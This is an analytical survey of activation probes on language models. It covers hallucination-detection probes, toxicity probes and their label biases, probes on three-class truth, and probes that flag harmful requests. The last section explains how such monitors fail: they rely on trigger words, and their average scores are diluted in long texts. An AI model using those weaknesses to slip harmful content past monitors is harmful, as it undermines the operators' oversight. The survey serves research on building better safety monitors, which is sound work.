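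The size of the problem depends on the questions and the sampling temperature. On TruthfulQA, where models tend to repeat common human misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77–0.92 for accuracy probes. Lower temperatures make the samples more alike, and *HACK* (2025) reports more confident errors at 0.5 than at 1. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, so some of the errors they counted as self-consistent might have varied at 1, the temperature used in training semantic entropy probes.

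### Getting more from fewer samples

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) also reduces the number of samples needed to estimate semantic entropy, without using a probe. Its estimate accounts for the uncertainty that remains after only a few samples. The usual formula treats the observed share of each meaning as its true probability, so it gives an entropy of zero for a single sample and for any larger set in which all answers agree.

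Ciosek and colleagues instead start with a prior belief about how probable each meaning is, update it with the observed counts, and average the entropy over the updated belief. Suppose a question has two possible meanings and every way of dividing the probability between them is equally likely beforehand. One sample then gives an expected entropy of 0.50. Ten samples that all agree give 0.25 rather than zero, because the model may still produce the other meaning on rare occasions. In practice the number of possible meanings is unknown, so the method also uses a probability distribution over that number, based on a small separate set of questions.

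The model's probabilities narrow the estimate further. If the model gave the sampled answer "It's Paris" a probability of 0.95, all answers that mean Paris must together have at least 0.95, so the entropy has to be low. This is why the estimator is useful even with one sample. The method can also keep sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so it takes more samples for hard questions than for easy ones. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' estimator to reach the same AUROC. It takes much more computation than a probe but requires hardly any training data. Ciosek and colleagues point out that it can be combined with probes, for example by reducing the computation needed to produce their training labels.

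*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes several other estimators that measure how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into separate groups, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" could count as nearly the same answer. It also combines semantic entropy with the uncertainty of individual tokens across the sampled answers, but this method, too, has difficulty detecting errors that the model makes with consistent confidence.

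### Tests since 2024

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They trained semantic entropy probes and accuracy probes on four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the hidden state at the last token before the answer, and used a language model to grade the answers. Each dataset had 1,000 questions, with 15% held out for testing. The table shows AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the models.

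| Method | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Accuracy probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |
| Both probes combined | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.662 |

The accuracy probe did better in nine of the twelve model-dataset combinations, and the three exceptions were all on BioASQ. With only 150 test questions, each comparison is uncertain by several points, but the overall pattern is less favourable to semantic entropy probes than the near-tie of 2024. The two probes also partly complement each other. Combining them with a second logistic regression on their two scores matched ten-sample semantic entropy on TriviaQA without any sampling, but did worse than it on the medical datasets.

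Phillips and colleagues also studied systems that answer only when their estimated risk is low enough. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an entropy of exactly zero and nine of those 60 are wrong. Any threshold that lets the system answer at all accepts all 60, so its error rate cannot fall below 15%. They observed a similar floor for Ministral 8B on BioASQ, where the entropy-based methods could not reduce the error rate to 15% while the system still answered a useful share of the questions. Adding the accuracy probe lowered the floor.

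All of these tests were in-distribution, so they don't test the main claim of 2024, that semantic entropy probes transfer better to new datasets. Most later work that uses the probes doesn't test it either. Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, builds them into a detector for models that answer from retrieved documents and reports gains of 3–10% over the version without them. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) adapts them to code by grouping programs by what they do when run. Benchmark scores under this name also need checking, because the "Semantic Entropy Probe" in *OpenHalDet* (2026) is trained on labels that mark each answer as correct or hallucinated, which makes it an accuracy probe.

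Accuracy probes in newer models still do worse on datasets they weren't trained on, the weakness that let semantic entropy probes outperform them. Srey and colleagues found that accuracy probes performed clearly worse on other datasets, especially those with a different kind of task. All their probes predicted correctness, so the study doesn't show whether semantic entropy probes would do better.

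Tan and colleagues' results suggest that semantic entropy probes may not always beat accuracy probes on new datasets. When trained on either SciQ or TriviaQA and tested on the other, their accuracy probes beat full semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, on self-consistent errors in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and on inconsistent errors in five. Semantic entropy probes always fell short of full semantic entropy in Kossen and colleagues' tests, so they would probably have done worse than the accuracy probes here too. However, transfer was easier in Tan and colleagues' tests than in Kossen and colleagues', because SciQ and TriviaQA both ask for short facts and each probe was trained on the same kind of error it had to detect.

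## Reading toxicity from hidden states

Whether a text is toxic depends on people's judgement, and reasonable people disagree. A toxicity probe predicts the label or score that a particular group of raters, or a particular program, gave to a text, so it also learns the systematic mistakes in those labels or scores.

### Where the labels come from

Many toxicity probes are trained on a set of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, released in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google unit. According to Hugging Face, human raters labelled the comments for toxic behaviour. Each comment has six yes-or-no labels (toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate), and several can apply at once.

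A yes-or-no label doesn't show how far the raters agreed. According to TensorFlow, the labels in Jigsaw's set of non-English comments record whether a majority of annotators rated each comment toxic, so a comment that seven out of ten people find toxic gets the same label as one that all ten do. Jigsaw later published individual ratings from almost 9,000 people, with three to ten raters for most comments. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains that researchers can use these ratings to predict the probability that any one person would find a comment toxic.

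Human ratings are too slow and expensive for the large numbers of texts that language models produce, so researchers often use an automatic scorer, usually the Perspective API. It scores a text between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for several narrower attributes. RealToxicityPrompts, a common test set, contains about 100,000 openings of real texts, their original continuations, and toxicity scores from Perspective. RealToxicityPrompts defines toxic text as text likely to make people leave a discussion.

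A probe trained on Perspective scores learns to predict another model's output. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of texts that mention a minority group, the probe can learn the same error, which will count as correct when the probe is tested against Perspective scores. A similar problem arose with answer length, where a bias shared by a detector and its labels raised the AUROC.

Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Probing*, measured how far Perspective's scores depend on single words. They scored each prompt as a whole, scored every word in it separately, and took the difference:

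word sensitivity = score of the most toxic word − score of the whole prompt

Suppose "kill" alone scores 0.5 for threat, but "I need to kill an hour" scores only 0.1. The word sensitivity is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If the highest-scoring word in "I know where you live" gets 0.05 and the whole sentence gets 0.45, the sensitivity is −0.4. These scores are invented, but the measured averages were positive for general toxicity, profanity and sexually explicit text, and around zero or negative for insults, identity attacks and threats. A probe can thus detect much profanity by recognising swear words, but it needs information about how words combine to detect threats.

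### When nine comments in ten are harmless

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained what has become the standard toxicity probe. They needed a toxicity direction to study how fine-tuning reduces toxic output. They ran Jigsaw comments through GPT-2 medium, a small 24-layer model from 2019, averaged the last layer's hidden states over all tokens, and fitted a linear classifier on 90% of the comments. It classified 94% of the remaining comments correctly.

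That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, repeated the procedure with mGPT, a multilingual model, and give the number of comments in each class. There are 15,294 toxic comments and 144,277 non-toxic ones, so a classifier that always answers "non-toxic" is right for

144,277 / 159,571 = 90.4%

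of them. Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), in *DAPI*, fitted the same kind of probe to GPT-2 Large, with the same class counts.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out comments |
|---|---|
| Always "non-toxic" (if the mix is unchanged) | 90.4% |
| Cho and colleagues, GPT-2 Large | 91% |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2 medium | 94% |
| Li, Yong and Bach, mGPT | 94.31% |

The comparison depends on whether the held-out comments have the same mix of classes as the full set. Lee and colleagues do not give the class balance of their validation set. They also report a dataset of 561,808 comments, far more than the 159,571 in the other two studies, without explaining the difference. Li, Yong and Bach held out a tenth of the 159,571 comments, and Cho and colleagues describe a 90:10 split of the same data. Neither study mentions rebalancing, so 90.4% is probably the right baseline for both. If so, the probe on GPT-2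 Large was barely more accurate than giving every comment the same label.

With an accuracy of 94.31%, the mGPT probe could be poor or excellent by a moderator's standards, depending on which kind of errors it made. A random tenth of the data has about 15,957 comments, of which 1,529 are toxic, so this accuracy means about 908 errors. If all of them are toxic comments that the probe missed, it caught only 621, or 41%. If all of them are false alarms, it caught every toxic comment and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones.

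Li, Yong and Bach also report an AUROC of 0.862 on Jigsaw's separate test set. AUROC is a better measure because the share of toxic comments doesn't affect it. The score shows that the probe does much better than giving every comment the same answer, but the probe still ranks a random harmless comment above a random toxic one about 14% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also looked up which words in GPT-2's vocabulary lie closest to the probe's direction, and nearly all of them were obscenities. This fits the Jigsaw training data, which has 8,449 obscene comments but only 478 threats. A probe that detected little besides swearing would still find a large share of what the raters called toxic.

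### Toxicity of the prompt and of the continuation

Jigsaw probes classify text that people wrote. Developers also need to know whether a model's hidden states reveal the toxicity of what it is writing or about to write. Waldis and colleagues tested this on more than 20 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from families including OLMo, Llama and Mistral. They tested base models, instruction-tuned versions and earlier training checkpoints.

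They took 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, had each model write 25 continuations of each, and scored the prompts and continuations for toxicity with Perspective. They then averaged the hidden states at every layer, separately for prompt and continuation tokens, and trained linear probes to predict the scores rather than toxic or non-toxic labels. They measured success by the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual scores, which is 0 for no linear relation and 1 for a perfect one. Its square is the share of the variation in scores that a linear prediction accounts for.

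| Set-up | Hidden states | Score to predict | Highest correlation | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt | Prompt | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Forward | Continuation | Prompt | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Output | Continuation | Continuation | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Backward | Prompt | Most toxic of the 25 continuations | 0.67 | 0.45 |

These are averages over six base models and six toxicity attributes. Waldis and colleagues trained 20 probes for each case, with different data splits and random seeds, and checked the pattern with Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure.

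The most surprising result comes from the Forward set-up, where hidden states recorded while the model writes are almost as informative about the toxicity of the prompt as about the toxicity of the text it is producing. Attention gives every new token access to the prompt, and the correlation takes six layers to exceed 0.60, which is consistent with a gradual transfer of information from the prompt.

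A probe that predicts a toxic continuation before the model writes it, as the Backward result might suggest is possible, could be detecting only the toxicity of the prompt. Toxic prompts lead to more toxic continuations. The most toxic continuation averages 0.61 for prompts that score at least 0.5, compared with 0.25 for other prompts, so the prompt's toxicity alone would predict the continuation's fairly well. To test whether the hidden states contain anything more, one could predict the worst continuation's toxicity from the prompt's Perspective score, then measure how much the probe improves the prediction. This would serve the same purpose as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' text baseline for accuracy probes.

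The target in the Backward set-up is also quite demanding of the model. If every continuation has a 5% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one of 25 is toxic is

1 − 0.95²⁵ = 0.72

so a high score can mean that the model writes toxic text only occasionally. The same arithmetic weakens one of Waldis and colleagues' comparisons with people. They find that models amplify toxicity more than human writers, because the models' continuations of toxic prompts score 0.27 higher than the original ones. However, they compare the worst of 25 machine continuations with a single human one.

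### Differences between attributes and models

Probes predicted general toxicity better than threats, and in general did better on attributes for which single words matter.

| Attribute | Average score of prompts | Word sensitivity | Most toxic continuation of toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General toxicity | 0.19 | Positive | 0.67 |
| Profanity | 0.12 | Positive | 0.63 |
| Insult | 0.10 | Around zero or negative | 0.57 |
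| Sexually explicit | 0.08 | Positive | 0.67 |
| Identity attack | 0.06 | Around zero or negative | 0.55 |
| Threat | 0.04 | Around zero or negative | 0.54 |

The models wrote more toxic text on the attributes that probes could read more easily. The correlation varied by layer and reached 0.81 in the Input set-up, 0.77 in Forward and Output, and 0.69 in Backward.

Part of this pattern may come from the measure. A correlation depends on how much the scores vary as well as on how accurate the probe is. Suppose that a probe predicts the true toxicity of a text perfectly, but the labels contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If true toxicity has a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is

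0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.89

and if it has a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation is only 0.71. Threat scores average 0.04, so most of them must be close to zero and probably vary little. A lower correlation for threats could thus arise even if the hidden states represented threats just as well as profanity.

The comparison between models has the same difficulty. Among 12 base and instruction-tuned models, probes read the *prompt's* toxicity better from the hidden states of the less toxic models, but read the *continuation's* toxicity less well. In the Forward set-up with toxic prompts, the correlation between how well probes read the prompt's toxicity and how toxic the model's output was reached −0.89. Waldis and colleagues conclude that models write less toxic text when they encode more information about the toxicity of the input.

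This is plausible for the prompt, because every model read the same prompts and the probes had to predict the same scores. For the continuation, a simpler explanation may be that the scores vary less when a model rarely writes anything toxic, which leaves less variation for a probe to predict. Instruction tuning reduced the average toxicity of the worst continuation from 0.62 to 0.33 for toxic prompts and from 0.25 to 0.09 for the others. The 12 models are also six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, so any other difference between the two types would contribute to both correlations.

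Waldis and colleagues found that the probes' results stayed about the same when they reduced the models' numerical precision to four bits. Changing the instruction to continue a text, across four wordings, noticeably changed the models' toxicity but shifted the correlation in the Input set-up by only about 0.001. In OLMo, the information about toxicity was close to its final strength after 100,000 training steps, the second of the six checkpoints tested.

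### Early layers or late layers

Averaged over the six base models, the correlation peaked in the first third of the layers, then declined through the middle third and further towards the end. The results also became less consistent across splits and seeds. Layers 1 and 23 gave similar correlations, but the standard deviation was 0.006 at layer 1 and 0.038 at layer 23. The models gave similar results in the lower layers and differed more in the upper ones. Sexually explicit text was easiest to detect in the lowest layers. The correlation peaked somewhat later for attributes that depend more on context, such as identity attacks, for which it peaked at layer 7.

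This appears to contradict Lee and colleagues, who place toxicity in the upper half of GPT-2. They searched the individual vectors that the model's MLPs can add to the residual stream and kept those most similar to their probe's direction. The examples they list come from layers 12 to 19 of 24, and most raise the probability of insults, obscenities or sexual terms. A later version of the study extends the analysis to Llama-2-7B.

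Waldis and colleagues measure how well a linear probe can predict toxicity from the hidden states at each layer, while Lee and colleagues look for the places where the model adds something that makes toxic words more likely. An insult in the input could be detectable in layer 3 even if the model only starts to compute its reply in layer 15. Waldis and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which lower layers compute information about the text and upper layers turn that information into words.

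The search method also favours later layers, because Lee and colleagues compared every MLP vector with a probe from the last layer, and the toxicity direction changes across the network. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) trained logistic regression probes at many layers of Llama-3.1-8B and compared their directions. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) was below 0.5 for most pairs of layers. Neighbouring layers were moderately similar, and the late layers resembled one another more than the early ones did. The search could therefore miss a vector that promotes toxicity in an early layer, because the vector may have little in common with the last layer's probe.

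A cosine of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees, is far above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. So the directions at different layers are related, but a probe from one layer would be a poor choice for another. Some of the difference could come from the fitting, because two logistic regressions can classify almost equally well with rather different weights. Training two probes on separate halves of the data at a single layer would show how large this effect is.

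Atil and colleagues disagree with Waldis and colleagues about the early layers. Atil's group concluded that the toxicity signal is stronger in late layers, partly because toxic texts had the largest projection onto the probe's direction there. This is weak evidence, because a projection also grows with the length of the hidden-state vectors, which tends to increase from layer to layer.

The choice of tokens may also explain some of the disagreement. Waldis and colleagues averaged over all tokens, so a swear word's vector is part of the average from the first layer. Averaged early states work much like a list of the words in the text, which is enough to detect profanity. Atil and colleagues used only the last token, which has no information about an earlier swear word until attention moves it there. They report that last-token probes consistently had a higher AUROC than averaged ones, because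 averaging loses useful information. The claim that toxicity is easiest to read in the lower layers may therefore hold mainly for averaged states and for labels that depend on single words.

MLP vectors like those Lee and colleagues identified are also only part of the mechanism. Yang, Sondej and colleagues report in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of the effect of DPO, a common method of detoxifying models.

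### Toxic text in the training data

Developers often filter toxic text out of a model's training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked how this affects the model's representation of toxicity. They expected a rarely seen feature would have to share its direction with other features, because a network represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions.

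They first tested this in a toy transformer that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. They measured each feature's entanglement, the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the average entanglement cannot be lower than 0.43. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others. Adding examples of it lowered its entanglement towards the others' average of about 0.8.

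They then trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. To compare the models at these two extremes, they fitted a linear probe to the output of every attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) at the last token of 8,960 texts from ToxiGen. Human annotators labelled the texts in this dataset, which are machine-written statements, many of them hateful without using offensive words.

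Average probe accuracy was higher in the model trained with 4chan text. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0002) but small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18, apparently in percentage points. Li, Chen and colleagues emphasized the most accurate attention heads instead, since the model trained with 4chan text had more heads with unusually high accuracy. They also fitted probes on Jigsaw comments and listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to the probe direction from the most accurate layer. About 11 of these were toxic words in the model trained with 4chan text, compared with about six in the other model. The better direction also made the model trained with 4chan text easier to detoxify by steering.

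The significance test compares attention heads, which are not independent of each other within one network. It supports the claim that these particular models differ, but is weaker evidence of how the result would vary across many trained pairs of models. Still, the toy model predicted the direction of the effect, and ToxiGen is a hard test because a probe cannot succeed on it by detecting swear words alone.

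### From one category or language to another

If raters' labels mostly reflect obscenity, a probe trained on them may miss other kinds of toxicity. To investigate this, Cho and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of four Jigsaw categories, plus one for toxic comments that fit none of them. The probes assigned comments to the four categories with 76% accuracy.

The table shows the cosine similarity between some of the directions. Cho and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that penalizes similar directions, and refitted the probes.

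| Pair of categories | Cosine | Cosine with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Insult and obscene | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Insult and identity hate | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Identity hate and threat | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Insult and threat | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Obscene and threat | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Average of all ten pairs | 0.36 | 0.25 |

The similarity between insults and obscenity comes partly from how the comments were labelled. Of the 15,294 toxic comments, 5,707 have no specific category label. The remaining 9,600 or so have 18,209 category labels in total, almost two each, so many comments must be labelled both insulting and obscene.

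The penalty made the threat direction almost perpendicular to the insult and obscenity directions, but lowered accuracy only from 76% to 75%. Many directions evidently classify the data about equally well, so a low cosine between two probes is not enough to show that the model represents two kinds of toxicity separately.

The words closest to the identity hate direction were mostly names of groups, such as "gays", "homosexuals" and "Jews", rather than slurs. A probe with this direction could therefore give a high score to a harmless sentence about a gay couple. The dataset has only 478 threats, and the items closest to the threat direction included "murdering" but also fragments of code such as "ThumbnailImage", which suggests that the probe had too few examples. With the penalty, the closest items were "kill", "stabbing" and similar words.

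Cho and colleagues give indirect evidence that probes transfer poorly between categories of toxicity. When they subtracted a single general toxicity direction during generation, toxicity fell by almost half for obscene and insulting prompts, but by 41% for threats and 32% for identity attacks. They do not report how well the probe for one category detects another.

The evidence for transfer between languages is also indirect. Li, Yong and Bach trained their probe on English comments only, then selected the 100 MLP vectors in mGPT closest to its direction. Thirty-six of these were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Some of the vectors raised the probability of words with related meanings in several languages, such as the words for "sex" in English, Russian, Spanish and German. The matching neurons also responded to toxic prompts in many of the 17 languages tested, and suppressing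 them reduced toxicity in all 17.

These results suggest that the English direction overlaps with something mGPT uses across languages. Li, Yong and Bach did not score the probe on other languages, so the results don't show how accurate it would be on them. Jigsaw's multilingual comments, which include Turkish, Italian and Russian, could be used to test this. Accuracy would probably vary by language, as the effect of training mGPT on English examples of toxic and harmless text did. That training reduced toxicity least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, for which mGPT had the least training text. The reduction was larger in languages whose sentences have representations close to those of their English translations (a correlation of 0.73).

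### Harmful and high-stakes requests

A polite request for help with a crime contains no toxic language, but a chatbot's operator may care about it more than about swearing. Several groups have therefore trained probes to detect harmful requests, and their conclusions differ on how well such probes transfer.

McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used several kinds of probe to detect a broad category of conversations, those whose text suggests they could lead to significant harm. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on realistic data from other sources, where the mean AUROC was above 0.91. The probes performed comparably to medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same task, with about a millionth of the computation.

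In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied probes that separate malicious from harmless requests and found that the probes performed worse on data from other sources. Simple classifiers that used only short word sequences performed about as well as the probes. They also ran controlled experiments, including tests on requests rewritten to remove the harmful meaning but keep the form. They concluded that the probes rely on trigger words and the way people phrase instructions rather than on what makes a request harmful.

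The two findings are compatible because a probe can transfer well by relying on superficial cues that occur in both datasets. Words such as "overdose" or "lawsuit" may signal high stakes in both a medical forum and a customer-service log. An AUROC of 0.91 on new data shows that the probe detects something useful there, but it is weak evidence about cases where wording is a poor guide to harm, such as a novelist's question about poison. Testing a word-based classifier on the same new data would show how much of the score requires hidden states. A probe can also separate malicious from harmless training examples by grammar if all the malicious ones are instructions and many of the harmless ones are ordinary questions.

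Google DeepMind has tried such probes in a commercial product. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), its researchers describe work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed the probes that now run on user-facing versions of Gemini. Their main difficulty was that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. For a probe on averaged hidden states, the reason is easy to see, because a weighted sum of an average equals the average of the weighted sums:

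w · mean(h) = mean(w · h)

Suppose that 20 tokens in a harmful passage score +5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a text of 100 tokens, the average score is +0.2, and the probe flags the text. If the same passage appears in a text of 10,000 tokens, the average falls to −0.99 and the probe misses it.

Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but it also gives a long harmless text more chances to trigger a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, about 10% of harmless texts with 10,000 tokens will contain at least one. The DeepMind researchers found that a design based on maximum scores solved much of the problem with length but was not enough for other changes, such as the move from single requests to conversations with several turns. Good performance across all these changes required varied training data as well as a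 suitable design. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' diagnosis, since cues such as phrasing are less useful to a probe when harmful and harmless examples come in many forms.

### How many flags are right

Even a probe that transfers well will raise mostly false alarms if harmful messages are rare enough. Suppose that a probe detects 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that 1% of messages are harmful. Out of 10,000 messages:

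| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags (16%) are correct. In a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, 95% of the same probe's flags would be correct at the same threshold, and its AUROC would be unchanged.

Even perfect detection of harmful messages would barely raise the share of correct flags, to 17% (100 of 595). Reducing false alarms helps far more. If detection stayed at 95%, 49% of flags would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 91% at a rate of 0.1%. However, most probes catch fewer harmful messages at such strict thresholds.

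Another solution, recommended by both McKenzie and colleagues and the DeepMind researchers, is to use a probe, which needs little compute, as a first filter and have a language model check the messages it flags. In the example, the language model reads 590 messages instead of 10,000. If it also detects 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the probe's, about 90 harmful and 25 harmless messages remain flagged, so 78% of the final flags are right. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because the language model may well misclassify the same messages as the probe, such as a crime writer's question.

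## Tests of the two-class framing

Researchers train most truth, accuracy and semantic entropy probes on only two labels, such as true and false. This assumes that every input belongs to one of the two classes and that the classes lie at opposite ends of one axis in the space of hidden states. A logistic probe's formula includes both assumptions, so a statement with probability p of being true has probability 1 − p of being false.

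Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, challenge the two-class framing with statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They invented both names, so no model can have learned anything about either place. If a two-class probe gives the statement a 0.1 probability of being true, it implies a 0.9 probability of being false, even though the model has no reason to believe that Staakess lies somewhere else. They define a statement as true for the model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and neither otherwise. Because this definition concerns what the model knows, a statement about a city that doesn't exist isn't automatically false.

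A single axis can represent a third category. With thresholds of 0.8, a statement scored 0.5 counts as "neither", and an ideal two-class probe could give every unknown statement that score. Whether real probes do this has to be tested.

A probe score of 0.5 may mean that the model is undecided or that the probe is using a direction unrelated to truth. In the second case, "The city of Paris is in France" would also score about 0.5. Good calibration doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a probe that always outputs 0.5 is well calibrated when half the statements are true.

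### A probe with three classes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject three assumptions that they find in earlier work:

- Truth and falsehood lie on a single axis.
- The experimenter's labels match what the model knows, and the probe's scores show how confident the model is.
- The last token carries the whole signal.

The study tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters each. It used three new datasets in which about half the statements contain "not".

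| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." |
| Medical indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia." |
| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging." |

The researchers invented names by recording which short letter sequences tend to follow one another in real names and sampling new names from those frequencies. They then removed any name they could find in a database or a web search, which left 219 of the 500 generated city names. They kept each statement and its negation in the same part of the data, so that a probe was never trained on one and tested on the other.

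Their probe, called sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), treats a statement as a bag of tokens. A true statement should have at least one token whose hidden state carries a "true" signal, but the label doesn't show which token that is. Training has three stages:

1. A support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, tries to give every token in the negative bags a score of −1 or less. In a positive bag, it constrains only the average. If one of n tokens scores +1 and the others −1, the average is (2 − n)/n, so a bag of eight tokens should average at least −0.75.
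2. The fitted SVM scores all tokens from the positive bags. Tokens stay positive only if they are among the highest-scoring ones and belong to the part of the statement that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All others become negative.
3. An ordinary SVM learns from the relabelled tokens, ignoring which statement each came from.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train one such probe to separate true statements from the rest, another for false statements, and another for "neither". They rescale the three scores to z₁, z₂ and z₃ and convert them into probabilities that add up to one:

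p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃))

### Sets of labels instead of one label

The probe then uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of plausible labels instead of always choosing one. It measures how badly each candidate label fits by comparing the label's probability with the highest probability among the other labels:

misfit = (1 − (p_label − p_best other)) / 2

It computes the same quantity for the correct labels of a separate calibration set, about a fifth of the data. A candidate label enters the set if more than 10% of the calibration statements fit their own labels at least as badly. The shares in this example are invented:

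| Candidate label | Probability | Misfit | Calibration statements with at least this misfit | In the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.70 | 0.25 | 30% | Yes |
| False | 0.20 | 0.75 | 4% | No |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.80 | 3% | No |

If the prediction set contains only one label, such as "true", the probe predicts that label. If the set is empty or has several labels, the probe abstains. On average, the set includes the correct label at least 90% of the time, provided that new statements resemble the calibration data, but this may not hold for each class separately.

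The 10% cut-off also makes a very accurate probe abstain, because it excludes the worst-fitting tenth of statements even if the probe classifies them correctly. On city locations, sAwMIL made almost no mistakes but still abstained on about 13% of the true and false statements.

Even with conformal prediction, a probe's training labels can differ from what the model has learned. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is labeled "false". If a model has never learned where Bissau is, the statement should count as "neither" by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's definition, but the label trains the probe to output "false". The 90% guarantee also applies to the dataset's labels, not to what the model has learned.

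### How the probes classified the statements

For comparison, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested three two-class probes at the last token: a difference-of-means probe, Bürger and colleagues' method from *Truth is Universal*, and a classifier based on the main axes of variation. They trained and calibrated these probes on true and false statements only, and counted a statement as "neither" when its conformal set contained both labels or no label. They also trained an ordinary three-class SVM on the last token and asked each model directly, using a multiple-choice question.

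They report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. The table averages their per-model scores, using the best layer for each probe. The last column gives the average for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other two.

| Method | Cities | Medicines | Words | Applied to all tokens | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 | – | – |
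| Three two-class probes | 0.67–0.72 | 0.55–0.61 | 0.41 | 0.06–0.19 | 0.29–0.49 |
| Three-class SVM | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| sAwMIL, leaving out abstentions | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| sAwMIL, all statements | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

The two-class probes often put invented statements firmly in the true or false class. In Llama-3-8B, the difference-of-means probe labelled 66% of the invented city statements true and 17% false. In Gemma-2-9B it labelled 66% of them false, but in the chat version of the same model it labelled 79% of them true. Invented statements therefore do not reliably fall in the middle of the axis, or even at the same end across models. sAwMIL correctly identified at least 94% of the invented statements in every model and dataset.

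This is a real failure, but the scores understate how well the two-class probes separate true statements from false ones. Given these datasets' mix of classes, a probe that did this perfectly and split the invented statements evenly between true and false would score 0.66 on cities, 0.77 on medicines and only 0.51 on words, where 41% of the statements are invented. The two-class probes also lose about a tenth of the true and false statements to the conformal cut-off. Those count as errors, whereas sAwMIL's headline scores exclude its abstentions.

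The two-class scores are also somewhat uncertain because they don't always match the error rates in the same paper. For the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, the difference-of-means probe scores 0.80 on cities, but the listed error rates imply about 0.55.

sAwMIL loses its lead over the simpler three-class SVM when all statements are counted. At the last token, the SVM is slightly ahead on all three datasets, and sAwMIL is only slightly ahead on new datasets. Most of the improvement over two-class probes therefore seems to come from including "neither" examples in training. sAwMIL's more elaborate treatment of tokens contributes little to these scores.

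sAwMIL does have a clear advantage when a probe reads every token and the highest score decides the label. A last-token probe has never seen the middle of a sentence in training, and in several models the difference-of-means probe then called every statement true. A monitor that doesn't know where a claim ends would face this problem, but someone checking complete sentences would not.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad write that common probes sometimes do worse than asking the model. This is rare at the last token, where asking beat all three two-class probes in only one of the 48 combinations of model and dataset (Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct on cities, where asking scored 0.82). Asking does better than the probes more often when they read all tokens. The average score for asking is low partly because some base models did not follow the answer format. Mistral-7B, for example, did not choose a usable option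 for any statement.

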